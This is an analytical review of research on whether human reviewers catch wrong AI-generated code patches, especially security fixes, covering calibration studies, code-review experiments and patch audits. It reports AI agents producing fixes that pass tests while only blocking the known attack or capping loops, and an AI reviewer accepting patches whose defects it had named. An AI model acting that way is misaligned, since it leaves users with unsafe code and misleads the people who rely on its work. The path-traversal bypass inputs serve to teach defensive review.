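expected share correct = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

Here Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. A positive bias raises everyone's self-assessment. Noise above 1 pulls people's estimates closer together than their skills are, so the weakest overrate themselves most. Without AI, the noise was 1.78 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people and 1.53 in the second experiment. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that with AI, the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears and people of all skill levels overrate themselves.

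That conclusion depends on the model. In the plain averages from the first experiment, the lowest scorers still overestimated their scores by about 4.5 questions and the highest by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people about equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they were doing.

Koch uses these results to criticise the popular claim that AI makes the Dunning–Kruger curve steeper. Koch argues that beginners can now use AI to produce work that looks expert without the understanding that used to go with it, and that people judge themselves by how the work looks instead of by what they understand. Koch expects experts to suffer less from this because they can check the work against their own knowledge. The argument is plausible for code, but Koch says researchers still need to repeat the experiments with coding tasks. Koch also says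 that AI widens the gap between estimated and actual scores, but the second experiment doesn't support this.

If junior reviewers are no more overconfident than senior ones, that weakens one argument that wrong patches are especially dangerous for juniors, but not the others. Juniors may still accept more wrong patches because they recognise fewer faults.

There is no good evidence that expertise improves calibration. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2, which explains about 4% of the variation, and it may only show that people who rate themselves highly do so on every question. In Onagh and Nayebi's study, each extra point of self-rated Python proficiency on a five-point scale was associated with 5.6 points more overconfidence, but the interval, from −0.1 to 11.4,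 just includes zero. All the participants had taken a course on software requirements within five years, so the study provides little evidence about veteran programmers.

Experience seems to change what people are confident in. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from scientists who program, each about one task done with AI. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool's ability to do the task more than their own, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch cites, those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who trusted themselves more reported more active checking. However, an experiment with 249 people found that those who overestimated their own competence ignored good AI advice. An overconfident expert may therefore be more likely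 to reject a correct patch than to accept a wrong one, though people who worry about expert over-trust have the second mistake in mind.

### When reviewers stop checking

Few reviewers can check everything, so they largely rely on their confidence to decide when to stop, and they can feel confident for bad reasons. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that quick, fluent AI answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially for novices. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

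Among the scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, confidence in their own evaluation of the AI's output was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Just over half said they had run the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% had asked another person to review it. Their accounts don't show whether the code was right, so some of this confidence may have been justified.

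A team might ask reviewers to pass the patches they feel least sure about to a colleague. Suppose 30% of a reviewer's decisions are wrong and the colleague rechecks the least confident fifth. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, as it nearly was in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, the colleague will see a fifth of the mistakes, the same as with a random selection. With the AUC of 0.62 that Fernandes and colleagues measured, the colleague would see about 29% of them, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong decisions. The other 71% would not be rechecked. Senior reviewers' confidence might match their accuracy more closely, but nobody has yet measured this on patches, and *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) lists the calibration of junior and mid-level reviewers among the subjects that still need study.

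## Experiments with security reviewers and security fixes

If a patch for an ordinary bug still fails on some rare input, users may never notice, because they only meet that input by chance. But attackers search for such inputs, so a fix for a vulnerability has to stop every variant of the attack, not just the one in the bug report, without breaking the program for everyone else. Thinking up those variants is a large part of a security specialist's job, so specialists ought to be better than other developers at judging such fixes, but researchers have hardly tested this directly.

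### A path check that misses a variant

Suppose a website lets users download files from the folder `/srv/uploads`. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` receives a system file that lists the server's accounts. Specialists call this flaw path traversal. A repair tool offers this patch:

```python
def upload_path(name):
    name = name.replace("../", "")    # added
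    return "/srv/uploads/" + name

# the tests
assert upload_path("report.pdf") == "/srv/uploads/report.pdf"
assert upload_path("../../etc/passwd") == "/srv/uploads/etc/passwd"
```

Both tests pass, but `replace` goes through the name only once and doesn't recheck the result. If an attacker writes `....//`, the function deletes the `../` in the middle, and the remaining characters form a new `../`. A request for `....//....//etc/passwd` therefore becomes `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`, and the server returns the same system file as before.

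A general developer would probably write tests like these two, one for normal use and one for the reported attack, while a specialist would ask what else an attacker could send.

| Requested name | Who would think of it | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | Any developer | Returns the right file |
| `../../etc/passwd` | Anyone who has read the bug report | Keeps the request inside the folder |
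| `....//....//etc/passwd` | A specialist | Lets the attacker out |
| `..%2f..%2fetc/passwd` | A specialist | Changes nothing, so the attacker gets out if later code turns `%2f` into a slash |
| `..\..\secrets.txt` | A specialist | Changes nothing, so the attacker gets out on a Windows server |
| `2026/../2025/summary.pdf` | Someone who knows how people use the site | Breaks a harmless request by looking for `2026/2025/summary.pdf` |

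The middle column is only a guess at what is typical. Many general developers know the nested trick, and a specialist may forget about Windows.

A better patch would decode the name, work out which file it finally leads to, and refuse the request unless that file is inside `/srv/uploads`. This check doesn't require a list of all the variants. A reviewer who knows that can reject the first patch without finding a working attack, because deleting suspicious text from a name is the wrong approach.

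### Finding vulnerabilities in code

In most experiments on security review, people look for vulnerabilities in code rather than judge fixes. For a 2013 paper, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation that covers the same experiment, reports that the reviewers' performance varied widely but did not correlate with their experience or education. With only 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

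Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. They may have been more cautious, or spent longer on the task and written more down.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers notice a vulnerability when nobody has told them to look for one. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. Each participant received one of two versions at random. One version inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query. This allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the attacker's input becomes part of the query. The other version never checked whether a number was negative, although a negative number would benefit the user. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug.

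| | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the ordinary bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |
| Found the vulnerability at first | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

Both vulnerabilities arise because the program trusts input that it should check, and neither takes deep expertise to repair. But developers recognise SQL injection on sight, while they have to work out the negative-number attack for themselves. The participants who missed the unchecked number weren't careless in general, because more than half of that group found the ordinary bug. After the warning, eight people mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The nested path is more like the unchecked number than SQL injection, because a reviewer who knows that `../` is dangerous will see that the patch removes it and may look no further.

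The 80 people who had missed the vulnerability were warned only that the code contained one, and 20 of them then found it. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found it anyway.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem by randomly assigning the instructions. The researchers asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group of developers received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. Two more groups received the same security instructions plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items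 tailored to this code.

| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

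Braz and colleagues say that developers with security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the share of vulnerabilities that developers found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

Neither checklist added a significant benefit, even though both had items pointing to the two flaws. A benefit is still possible, since the tailored checklist's advantage of 7 percentage points for MD5 has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

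Years of experience made no significant difference in either experiment. In 2021, Braz and colleagues found that people who frequently reviewed code did better, as did people who said that they think about vulnerabilities when they write code. In the 2022 experiment, people who reported thinking about vulnerabilities were more likely to find the password in the log, but no more likely to find MD5. The 2022 participants rated their habits after learning what the flaws were, so those who had missed them may have rated themselves lower. The 2021 result is a little more trustworthy because participants answered before the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability.

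The developers' explanations suggest that instructions can direct reviewers' attention to security but can't supply missing knowledge, such as the fact that MD5 is broken. The only person who noticed the log without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff emails about this mistake. Of those who missed MD5 without instructions, ten said they lacked the knowledge or experience and five said they had been concentrating on something else. Among the developers who had been told to look for security problems and still missed MD5, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

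While designing the task, Braz and colleagues also had two security engineers try it, one with five years of professional security experience and one with two. Each found both flaws. This is encouraging, but two people are far too few to establish that specialists do better. At most 46% of the developers with security instructions found both flaws, so the chance that two of them picked at random would both have done so could be as high as about one in five.

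### Repairing vulnerabilities with a model's help

None of this code was machine-generated, and advice from a machine may weaken the effect of the instructions. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina in which 76 people worked with a version of ChatGPT that was deliberately set up to recommend MD5. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on ChatGPT. They were following advice rather than reviewing a finished change, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. But it leaves some doubt that telling reviewers to look for security problems would work as well on a patch that a model has presented as secure.

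Biolo and colleagues, at the University of Trento, plan to test people on security fixes. Each participant will try to repair four vulnerable Python programs from real open-source projects, two by hand and two with a language model, with 30 minutes for each. Participants will have to work out what the flaw is and where it is. They can run the visible tests as often as they like. These tests check that the program works and that it resists one particular attack. After a participant submits the final patch, hidden tests will run other attacks on the same flaw, much as a specialist would try the nested path.

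The researchers call a patch a "fake fix" if the program still works but fails any of the security tests. They expect more fake fixes with the model than without it. This definition covers both visible and hidden tests, so it includes patches that participants could see had failed. Those patches are unfinished and wouldn't deceive anyone who looked at the results. It would be useful to count them separately from patches that fail only hidden tests.

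So far they have run a pilot with eight PhD students, who had 20 minutes per program and used GPT-4o mini.

| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Program still worked | 9 | 8 |
| Program worked and resisted every attack | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Average time (minutes) | 15.6 | 13.8 |

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, the only two fake fixes were both in the manual condition. If two fake fixes were distributed at random among the 32 submissions, both would be in that condition about 24% of the time. Even if using the model led to fake fixes in one submission out of ten, a group of 16 submissions would contain none about 19% of the time. The students' comments fit the hypothesis better than the counts do. The students said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, and trusted the model's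 output without checking it much. Some noticed that changing a single line could be enough to pass the visible tests.

For the main study, Biolo and colleagues want to recruit 60 freelance developers, which would give 120 submissions in each condition. If an eighth of the manual submissions are fake fixes, as in the pilot, the rate with the model would have to be about a quarter for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fake fixes were rarer with the model in the pilot, but the planned test is one-sided and can only show that the model makes them more common. The participants may choose between GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are all small models and much less capable than the current leading ones.

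The researchers don't appear to have published results from the main study yet. The results won't settle whether specialists judge fixes better, because the researchers are deliberately recruiting general developers.

### Specialists who judge machine-generated fixes

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, came closest to a large expert review of machine-generated security fixes. Seven teams reached the final with systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers tested each patch against attacks found by any of the teams, so a patch could fail on a variant that its own system had missed. The competition's scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) also lists analysis and audits after the round.

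In *SoK*, a study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later gave 63 of the competition's vulnerabilities to two coding agents that had not competed as standalone systems: Claude Code, a general tool, and MultiRetrieval, which specialises in security. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received an input that triggered each flaw. The researchers checked automatically that the patched program built, that the attack no longer worked and that the functional tests passed. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed these checks.

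| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Rejected by the reviewers | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Accepted by the reviewers | 33 | 31 |

Zhang and colleagues present these figures as shares of patches, but the number of accepted patches for each agent equals the number of vulnerabilities it repaired. The table therefore seems to count vulnerabilities, and agents had several attempts at each one. If so, an agent got credit for a vulnerability when any of its attempts was right, and the share of wrong patches among all those that passed could be higher than reported.

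The review took two person-weeks, an average of at most about 45 minutes for each of at least 110 patches. That is far more than most reviewers can spend on a small change. Given that much time, careful readers, presumably with security training, can reject many patches that have passed every available test.

It is less clear how many wrong patches those reviewers accepted or how many good ones they rejected, because their own verdicts were the standard of correctness. Human raters often disagree about patches. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), they were unanimous on only 70.4% of 115 patches from repair tools.

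Reviewers need different kinds of knowledge to spot the faults that Zhang and colleagues describe. One patch secured an XML reader but left out a critical security setting, which a specialist in web security might well spot. Two other patches called for knowledge that security training doesn't cover. One, for an image library, stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The other required an understanding of how a network analysis program handles the registers that certain cameras and other devices use to announce themselves.

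Sometimes a reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge. In one of the competition's path traversal flaws, links inside an archive could lead outside the folder where the program unpacked it. One patch rewrote the links when it should only have checked where they led, a mistake that a reviewer thinking only about the attack would have missed.

In *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), four people with at least two years' experience in software security and C or C++ rated machine-generated fixes from 1 to 5 by how closely each matched the correct fix in meaning. The researchers counted a 3 as a success, although it meant that the fix had the key elements but was incomplete. This is a reasonable test of whether a tool produces useful drafts, but it provides little evidence about whether specialists would let a wrong fix through, because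 an incomplete security fix may still leave the code open to attack.

In a study by Steenhoek and colleagues, cited by Biolo and colleagues, 17 professional general developers tried an AI tool on production code and found only 25% of its security fixes useful without significant problems. Many of the rest contained placeholder code instead of a working repair, so the developers didn't need much security knowledge to reject them.

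### Would specialists do better?

There seems to be no experiment in which security specialists and general developers judge the same machine-generated vulnerability fixes. The case for specialists therefore has to rest on studies of people looking for vulnerabilities in ordinary code.

The best argument for using security specialists is that developers often miss security flaws because they aren't thinking about security, and specialists presumably think about it without a reminder. The difference between 3% and 46% for the password in the log shows how much that can matter. Much of this advantage should disappear when the patch fixes a known vulnerability, because every reviewer already knows from the bug report that security is at stake, but it should remain when a fix for an ordinary bug happens to open a security hole. Teams that send their specialists only labelled security fixes may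 be using them where their habit of thinking about security helps least.

Specialists should also know more, and a reminder is less of a substitute for knowledge. After the warning, 45 of the 52 developers who had missed the unchecked number still couldn't find it. The gap between specialists and other developers is probably largest on flaws like this one, which have no textbook pattern and require the reviewer to think like an attacker. It may be quite small for SQL injection, since 65 of 80 developers eventually found it.

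A specialist is worth the money only if the team couldn't get a better result by spending it another way. If two developers with security instructions had reviewed the code separately, at least one of them would have found the password in the log about 71% of the time, assuming their chances of missing it were independent. The real figure would be lower, because people tend to miss the same things. Even so, a single specialist who costs as much as both developers would find it hard to do better.

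Specialists may also reject more correct patches. Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues included code without a vulnerability, so they didn't measure how often security-minded reviewers raise false alarms. The master's students in Amsterdam, who were taking a security course, rejected about three quarters of the correct patches. Specialists might know enough to recognise a correct fix, or they might be as suspicious as the students.

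Whether specialists over-trust security tools is also untested. The students favored patches from whichever tool was labeled "security", even when the label was false. Specialists who have seen such tools fail may discount the label, while those who rely on a good scanner every day may be inclined to trust its patches.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to have a specialist review a patch when stopping the attack depends on foreseeing its variants, as with the path check. But the specialist may not notice if the patch breaks something else. In Zhang and colleagues' review, several patches that stopped the crash had also changed what the program did, and a reviewer would have had to know the program to notice the change.

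## Audits of wrong patches and the errors reviewers miss

In a patch audit, researchers examine patches from a repair tool or a model, often ones that have passed every test, and look for errors. An audit shows which errors the patches contain and how common each one is, but not which ones reviewers overlook. How common an error is doesn't determine how hard it is to spot. Auditors also usually have the developer's fix and plenty of time, and they don't record what an ordinary reviewer would have decided.

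### Seven kinds of error

Every audit has its own labels for errors, but most of the errors fit into seven kinds. Each example below is a line of Python that a patch might add.

| Error | Added line | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes only the symptom | `if steps > 10_000: break` | Ends an endless loop, but leaves whatever made it endless |
| Misses a variant | `if flag not in (True, False): raise TypeError` | Should refuse numbers, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and lets it through |
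| Misses a second location | `save(clean(text))` in `add_comment` | `edit_comment` still saves text without cleaning it |
| Deletes functionality | `if False and total < 0: raise ValueError` | The unwanted error disappears because the check never runs |
| Checks too strictly | `if "\n" in header: reject(header)` | Stops an attack that uses line breaks, but also refuses legal headers that run over several lines |
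| Misreads the requirement | `for attempt in range(3):` | The issue asked for up to three retries, and this allows one try and two retries |
| Adds a weakness | `limit = eval(form["limit"])` | Turns text into a number, but also runs any code that a user types in |

Several of these examples are simplified from real cases. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often put a fixed limit on a loop instead of repairing it. The example with `True` comes from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a paper on automatic reviewers.

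One patch can contain more than one kind of error. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a fault in the mathematics library sympy, which under one setting rejected ordinary points because it wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. A coding agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was on. This removed the symptom but also let through points that really do have imaginary coordinates.

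Deleting code is sometimes the right fix. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) studied repair tools that can only remove or skip code. One such tool disabled an `if` statement in a PHP function, which had the same effect as the developers' fix. But they also cite an experiment in which only 16% of the patches from one of these tools were correct, and 4.6% of those from another. A reviewer who distrusts every deletion, as some of the students in Amsterdam seemed to, would reject a few good patches from these tools and many more bad ones.

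Auditors also have to decide how much a patch must do to count as correct. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports on 51 plausible patches from its own tool for repairing vulnerabilities. Seventeen did the same as the developers' repair, 17 dealt acceptably with the reported fault but did not match the rest of that repair, and 17 broke something the program was meant to do. The success rate is a third if only the first group counts as correct, and two thirds if the second group also counts. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) uses the developers' fix only as a reference, because developers often treat just the symptom as well.

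### Fixes that leave the vulnerability open

The largest audit is *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) by 1Password, which sells password management software. The company launched a security research unit with the paper in August 2026. The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software including Linux and Chrome. These were harder to fix than most because a complete fix required changes in several places.

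ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch every vulnerability 540 times, using nine prompts in three environments. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model had looked up the real fix. The table's breakdown of failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
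| Fixed it, but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open | 49.3% |
| Fixed it, but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

By the company's count, the last three groups make up 53.9% of the patches. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without removing the code. One vulnerability, in the Spring AI library, let attackers send text to a component that would run it as a command. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the text before it reached the component. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so the attacker's choice of characters no longer matters. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that only 17% of patches fix the vulnerability robustly.

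When the prompt gave the models a wrong cause or a wrong direction for the fix, their success rate was about 15%. With correct guidance, it was 65% according to the reports in August, but the company's own summary, updated since then, gives 31%. The two figures may count different things, but both are at least double the rate with wrong guidance. A reviewer who checks the diagnosis before reading the code could therefore avoid many wrong patches, though the researchers did not test this.

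The percentages are less exact than they look, because the same two models graded the patches. A hostile but detailed critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites the full paper as saying that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches contained an off-by-one error (a count or boundary wrong by one), and the graders caught 24 of them. Adding the other 224 would raise the share of patches that add a vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8%. The graders' answer key contained the kernel maintainers' first fix, which had the same error, and not the correction the maintainers made one commit later. So experts on the project also missed at least one of these errors, if only briefly.

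1Password did not measure how well people fix the same six vulnerabilities, so there is no human baseline for the 26%. Both models tested are also out of date. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted that the researchers had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the companies presented as much better at security work.

A smaller audit separates the wrong patches that tests would catch from those that would reach a reviewer. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a model write five patches for each of 64 vulnerabilities in Java projects, and could evaluate 319 of the 320. Al-Maamari calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another, and Google has since replaced both with newer models. The model saw the code and the type of flaw but couldn't run anything. Al-Maamari then compiled each patched project, tried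 a known attack on it and ran the project's tests.

| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Stopped the attack and passed the tests | 79 (24.8%) |
| Passed the tests, but the attack still worked | 33 (10.3%) |
| Stopped the attack, but failed a test | 1 (0.3%) |
| Failed both | 164 (51.4%) |
| Did not compile | 42 (13.2%) |

If a team ran only the ordinary tests, 112 patches would reach the reviewer, and 33 (29%) would still be open to attack. The share was much higher for flaws in permissions, which decide who may do what. Ten of the 20 patches for these flaws passed the tests, and seven of those were still open to attack. The model fixed 45% of the endless loops but none of the input validation flaws in 40 attempts. Al-Maamari suggests that validating input requires knowing what each program should accept. These groups are small and come from one weak set-up, whereas current agents can run the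 attack themselves and try again. Still, a test suite that doesn't check permissions won't catch these flaws in a better model's patches either.

Running the known attack against a patch catches some wrong patches but not all. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a repair system that produced 77 patches that passed a benchmark's checks but were wrong. Of these, 44 were incomplete or blocked only the attack used in the check, and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. One patch, for the media program GPAC, protected the function that the attack went through but left several sibling functions that updated the same table vulnerable.

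### Fixes that change too much

Security patches most often fail by doing too little. Patches for ordinary bugs seem more likely to do too much, judging by Wang, Pradel and Liu's audit of patches from three coding agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. In that audit, 68 of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's selected tests failed the projects' full tests. Newer agents have long since overtaken these three.

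To look beyond the existing tests, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It finds the functions that a patch affects, shows a language model (GPT-4o mini) the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and asks for a test that one of them passes and the other fails. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

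A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. The 22 wrong patches had these faults:

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Repaired the issue but broke something else | 11 |
| Repaired only some cases of the issue | 6 |
| Added a harmful change that the repair didn't need | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error | 2 |

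Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of plausible patches were wrong. Applying the rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to all 260 differing patches gives about 74. The full tests had exposed another 23 outside that group, for a total of 97 out of 877. This estimate counts every unsettled patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing what the program was supposed to do, a problem ordinary reviewers also have.

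The researchers also looked at what caused the difference in each of the 77 cases. In 36, both patches made the same change in different ways, and in 16 they had nothing in common. In 21, the agent changed something the developers left alone, and in only 4 it left out something the developers changed. Many of the extra changes handled additional special cases. Such changes can make a program more robust, but they can also contradict what its users want.

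An extra change in a fix for an ordinary bug can also open a security hole. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in a study they have since updated, looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for SWE-bench issues. They ran three scanners on the files before and after each patch, kept only files in which at least two scanners reported something new, and checked those reports by hand.

| Source of the patches | Issues | Confirmed new vulnerabilities |
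|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | About 21,000 | 135 |
| Developers | The same | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 |
| Developers | The same | 2 |

Llama 3.3, which is now far behind current models, added about eleven times as many vulnerabilities as the developers, but still fewer than one for every 150 issues. GPT-5.4 nano, a more recent but small model, added 3 vulnerabilities to the developers' 2, which is no evidence of a difference. Three of the four agent systems on the smaller set added between 2 and 4 vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, added 44, but 35 of those came from three issues in which it had rewritten large parts of the project or, in one case, produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines. Nobody could review a patch that long line by line, but a reviewer could reject it for its size alone.

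The more troubling patches look reasonable. Asked to strengthen the way a program stored passwords, Llama wrote a check based on MD5, the outdated method that many developers in Braz and colleagues' study failed to notice. Sajadi and colleagues studied the patches before any human review and didn't limit the count to those that passed their tests. The counts therefore describe what the models wrote, and reviewers might have caught most of the flaws. The scanners also look mainly for known dangerous patterns, such as `eval`, and are likely to overlook a missing permission check.

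### Which errors people miss

To learn which errors get past reviewers, researchers need to record both the type of error and the reviewer's decision. The best evidence of this kind from real projects is about human-written code. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers review every change. They compared 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers had approved code containing one that came to light later.

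Reviewers more often caught defects that they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed defects that they could find only by running the program or understanding a larger part of it, such as poor input validation, authentication mistakes, and the use of memory or other resources after the program had released them. They caught less in changes that touched many directories, and more in bug fixes and longer reviews.

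Part of the difference between defect types may come from how Paul and colleagues found their cases. They found the caught defects by searching reviewers' comments for 105 terms, such as "overflow" and "race", and the missed ones in the project's list of security bugs. Defects with well-known names are easier to find by keyword. Still, the pattern agrees with Braz and colleagues' experiment, in which far more developers found the textbook SQL injection than the unchecked number.

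Paul and colleagues found that the more reviews a developer had done, the more likely they were to miss a defect. This is the most direct evidence from practice that experienced reviewers do worse, but it is weak. A project's busiest reviewers probably get the most difficult changes and have the least time for each. The study's statistical model includes 18 features of the reviews, but no set of features can fully measure how well hidden a defect was. Braz and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving everyone the same code, and frequent reviewers found the vulnerability more often. Paul and colleagues also don't say which types of defect the experienced reviewers missed, so their study can't show whether experience helps with some errors and not others.

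There is even less evidence on machine-generated fixes. The master's students in Amsterdam accepted wrong and partially correct patches at similarly low rates, but they rejected nearly every patch, so the similar rates don't show that the two kinds are equally hard to judge.

A reviewer can also notice an error and accept the patch anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but sometimes wrong patches. One of the models, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. Of 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shared. People may behave differently, but an experiment that records only "accept" or "reject" would count a person who saw the defect and thought it minor as someone who had missed it. More knowledge won't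 change that person's decision, but a clearer rule about what to reject might.

### Are omissions harder to see?

Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines a patch adds and removes. A common explanation for missed errors is that a diff can't show a line that should be there but isn't. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the related argument that reviewers easily spot obvious errors within the changed lines but may not see the damage a change does in parts of the program that depend on it. This is reasoning rather than measurement, and it combines the claim that omissions are harder to see than visible mistakes with the claim that the diff is the reason.

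There is good evidence that missing code is harder to find than extra code. Fry and Weimer (2010) asked 65 people from universities and industry to locate errors in Java code from textbooks, and collected 1,830 judgements. Participants were over five times more accurate at locating extra statements than missing ones. Some of that gap may come from the task, since it is easier to point to a bad line than to the place where a line should be. A reviewer, by contrast, only has to realise that something is missing.

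The same experiment counts against the second claim. Participants were searching programs for errors, not approving patches, and they still found missing statements much harder to spot. Showing reviewers the whole file instead of a diff will therefore probably not solve the problem. A more likely reason is that readers can see a mistake in the code, but must rely on their own idea of what the code should contain to notice an omission. This is an inference, but it would explain why people notice omissions when they have a list to check against, like the programmer in Kaufman and colleagues' study who saw that a check for whole numbers was missing.

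Reviewers also miss mistakes that are visible in the diff. The password in Braz and colleagues' log file was in plain view, yet hardly anyone noticed it without security instructions. In the sympy patch, the harmful condition is one of the added lines, but to see that it is wrong, a reviewer has to look up `im()` elsewhere in the library and find that the check misuses it. Mistakes that are visible but hard to recognize from the diff alone may be more common than omissions in ordinary bug fixes, since only 4 of the 77 differences that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined came from something the agent had left out. Omissions matter more in security fixes, where incomplete repairs are so common.

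A direct test would take correct patches, remove a necessary piece from some, put an error in others, and show them to reviewers with and without the surrounding code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* does the removal part of this test, with 34 patches that each lack a known piece and 37 complete ones for comparison, but its reviewers are six language models, including GPT-4.1. There seems to be no such experiment with people.

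If omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to supply what is missing, expertise should help most with these errors, but it would have to be relevant to the particular error. A security specialist might think of the attack variant that a path check lets through. Only someone who knows GPAC's code or searches it would think of the sibling functions that update the same table.

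## Evidence from maintainers and repositories on knowing the codebase

A programmer with twenty years' experience of C may never have opened GPAC. Programmers learn from general experience how programs tend to go wrong, and from working on a particular codebase how that program works and what its users rely on. Maintainers usually have both kinds of knowledge, so a study that finds them to be good reviewers doesn't show which kind made the difference.

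### What familiarity adds

Suppose people can't log in to a website if they type their email address with capital letters. An agent offers this patch:

```python
def find_user(email):
    email = email.lower()    # added
    return users.get(email)

# the test
users = {"ana@example.com": "Ana"}
assert find_user("Ana@Example.com") == "Ana"
```

The patch looks right and the test passes, but Bo can no longer log in. Until 2019 the site saved addresses exactly as people typed them, and Bo's old account is still under `Bo@Example.com`. The function now searches for `bo@example.com` and finds nothing. A safer patch would try the address as typed first, and convert it to lower case only if that fails.

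A maintainer could object to the patch for several reasons:

| Kind of knowledge | In this project | Problem with the patch |
|---|---|---|
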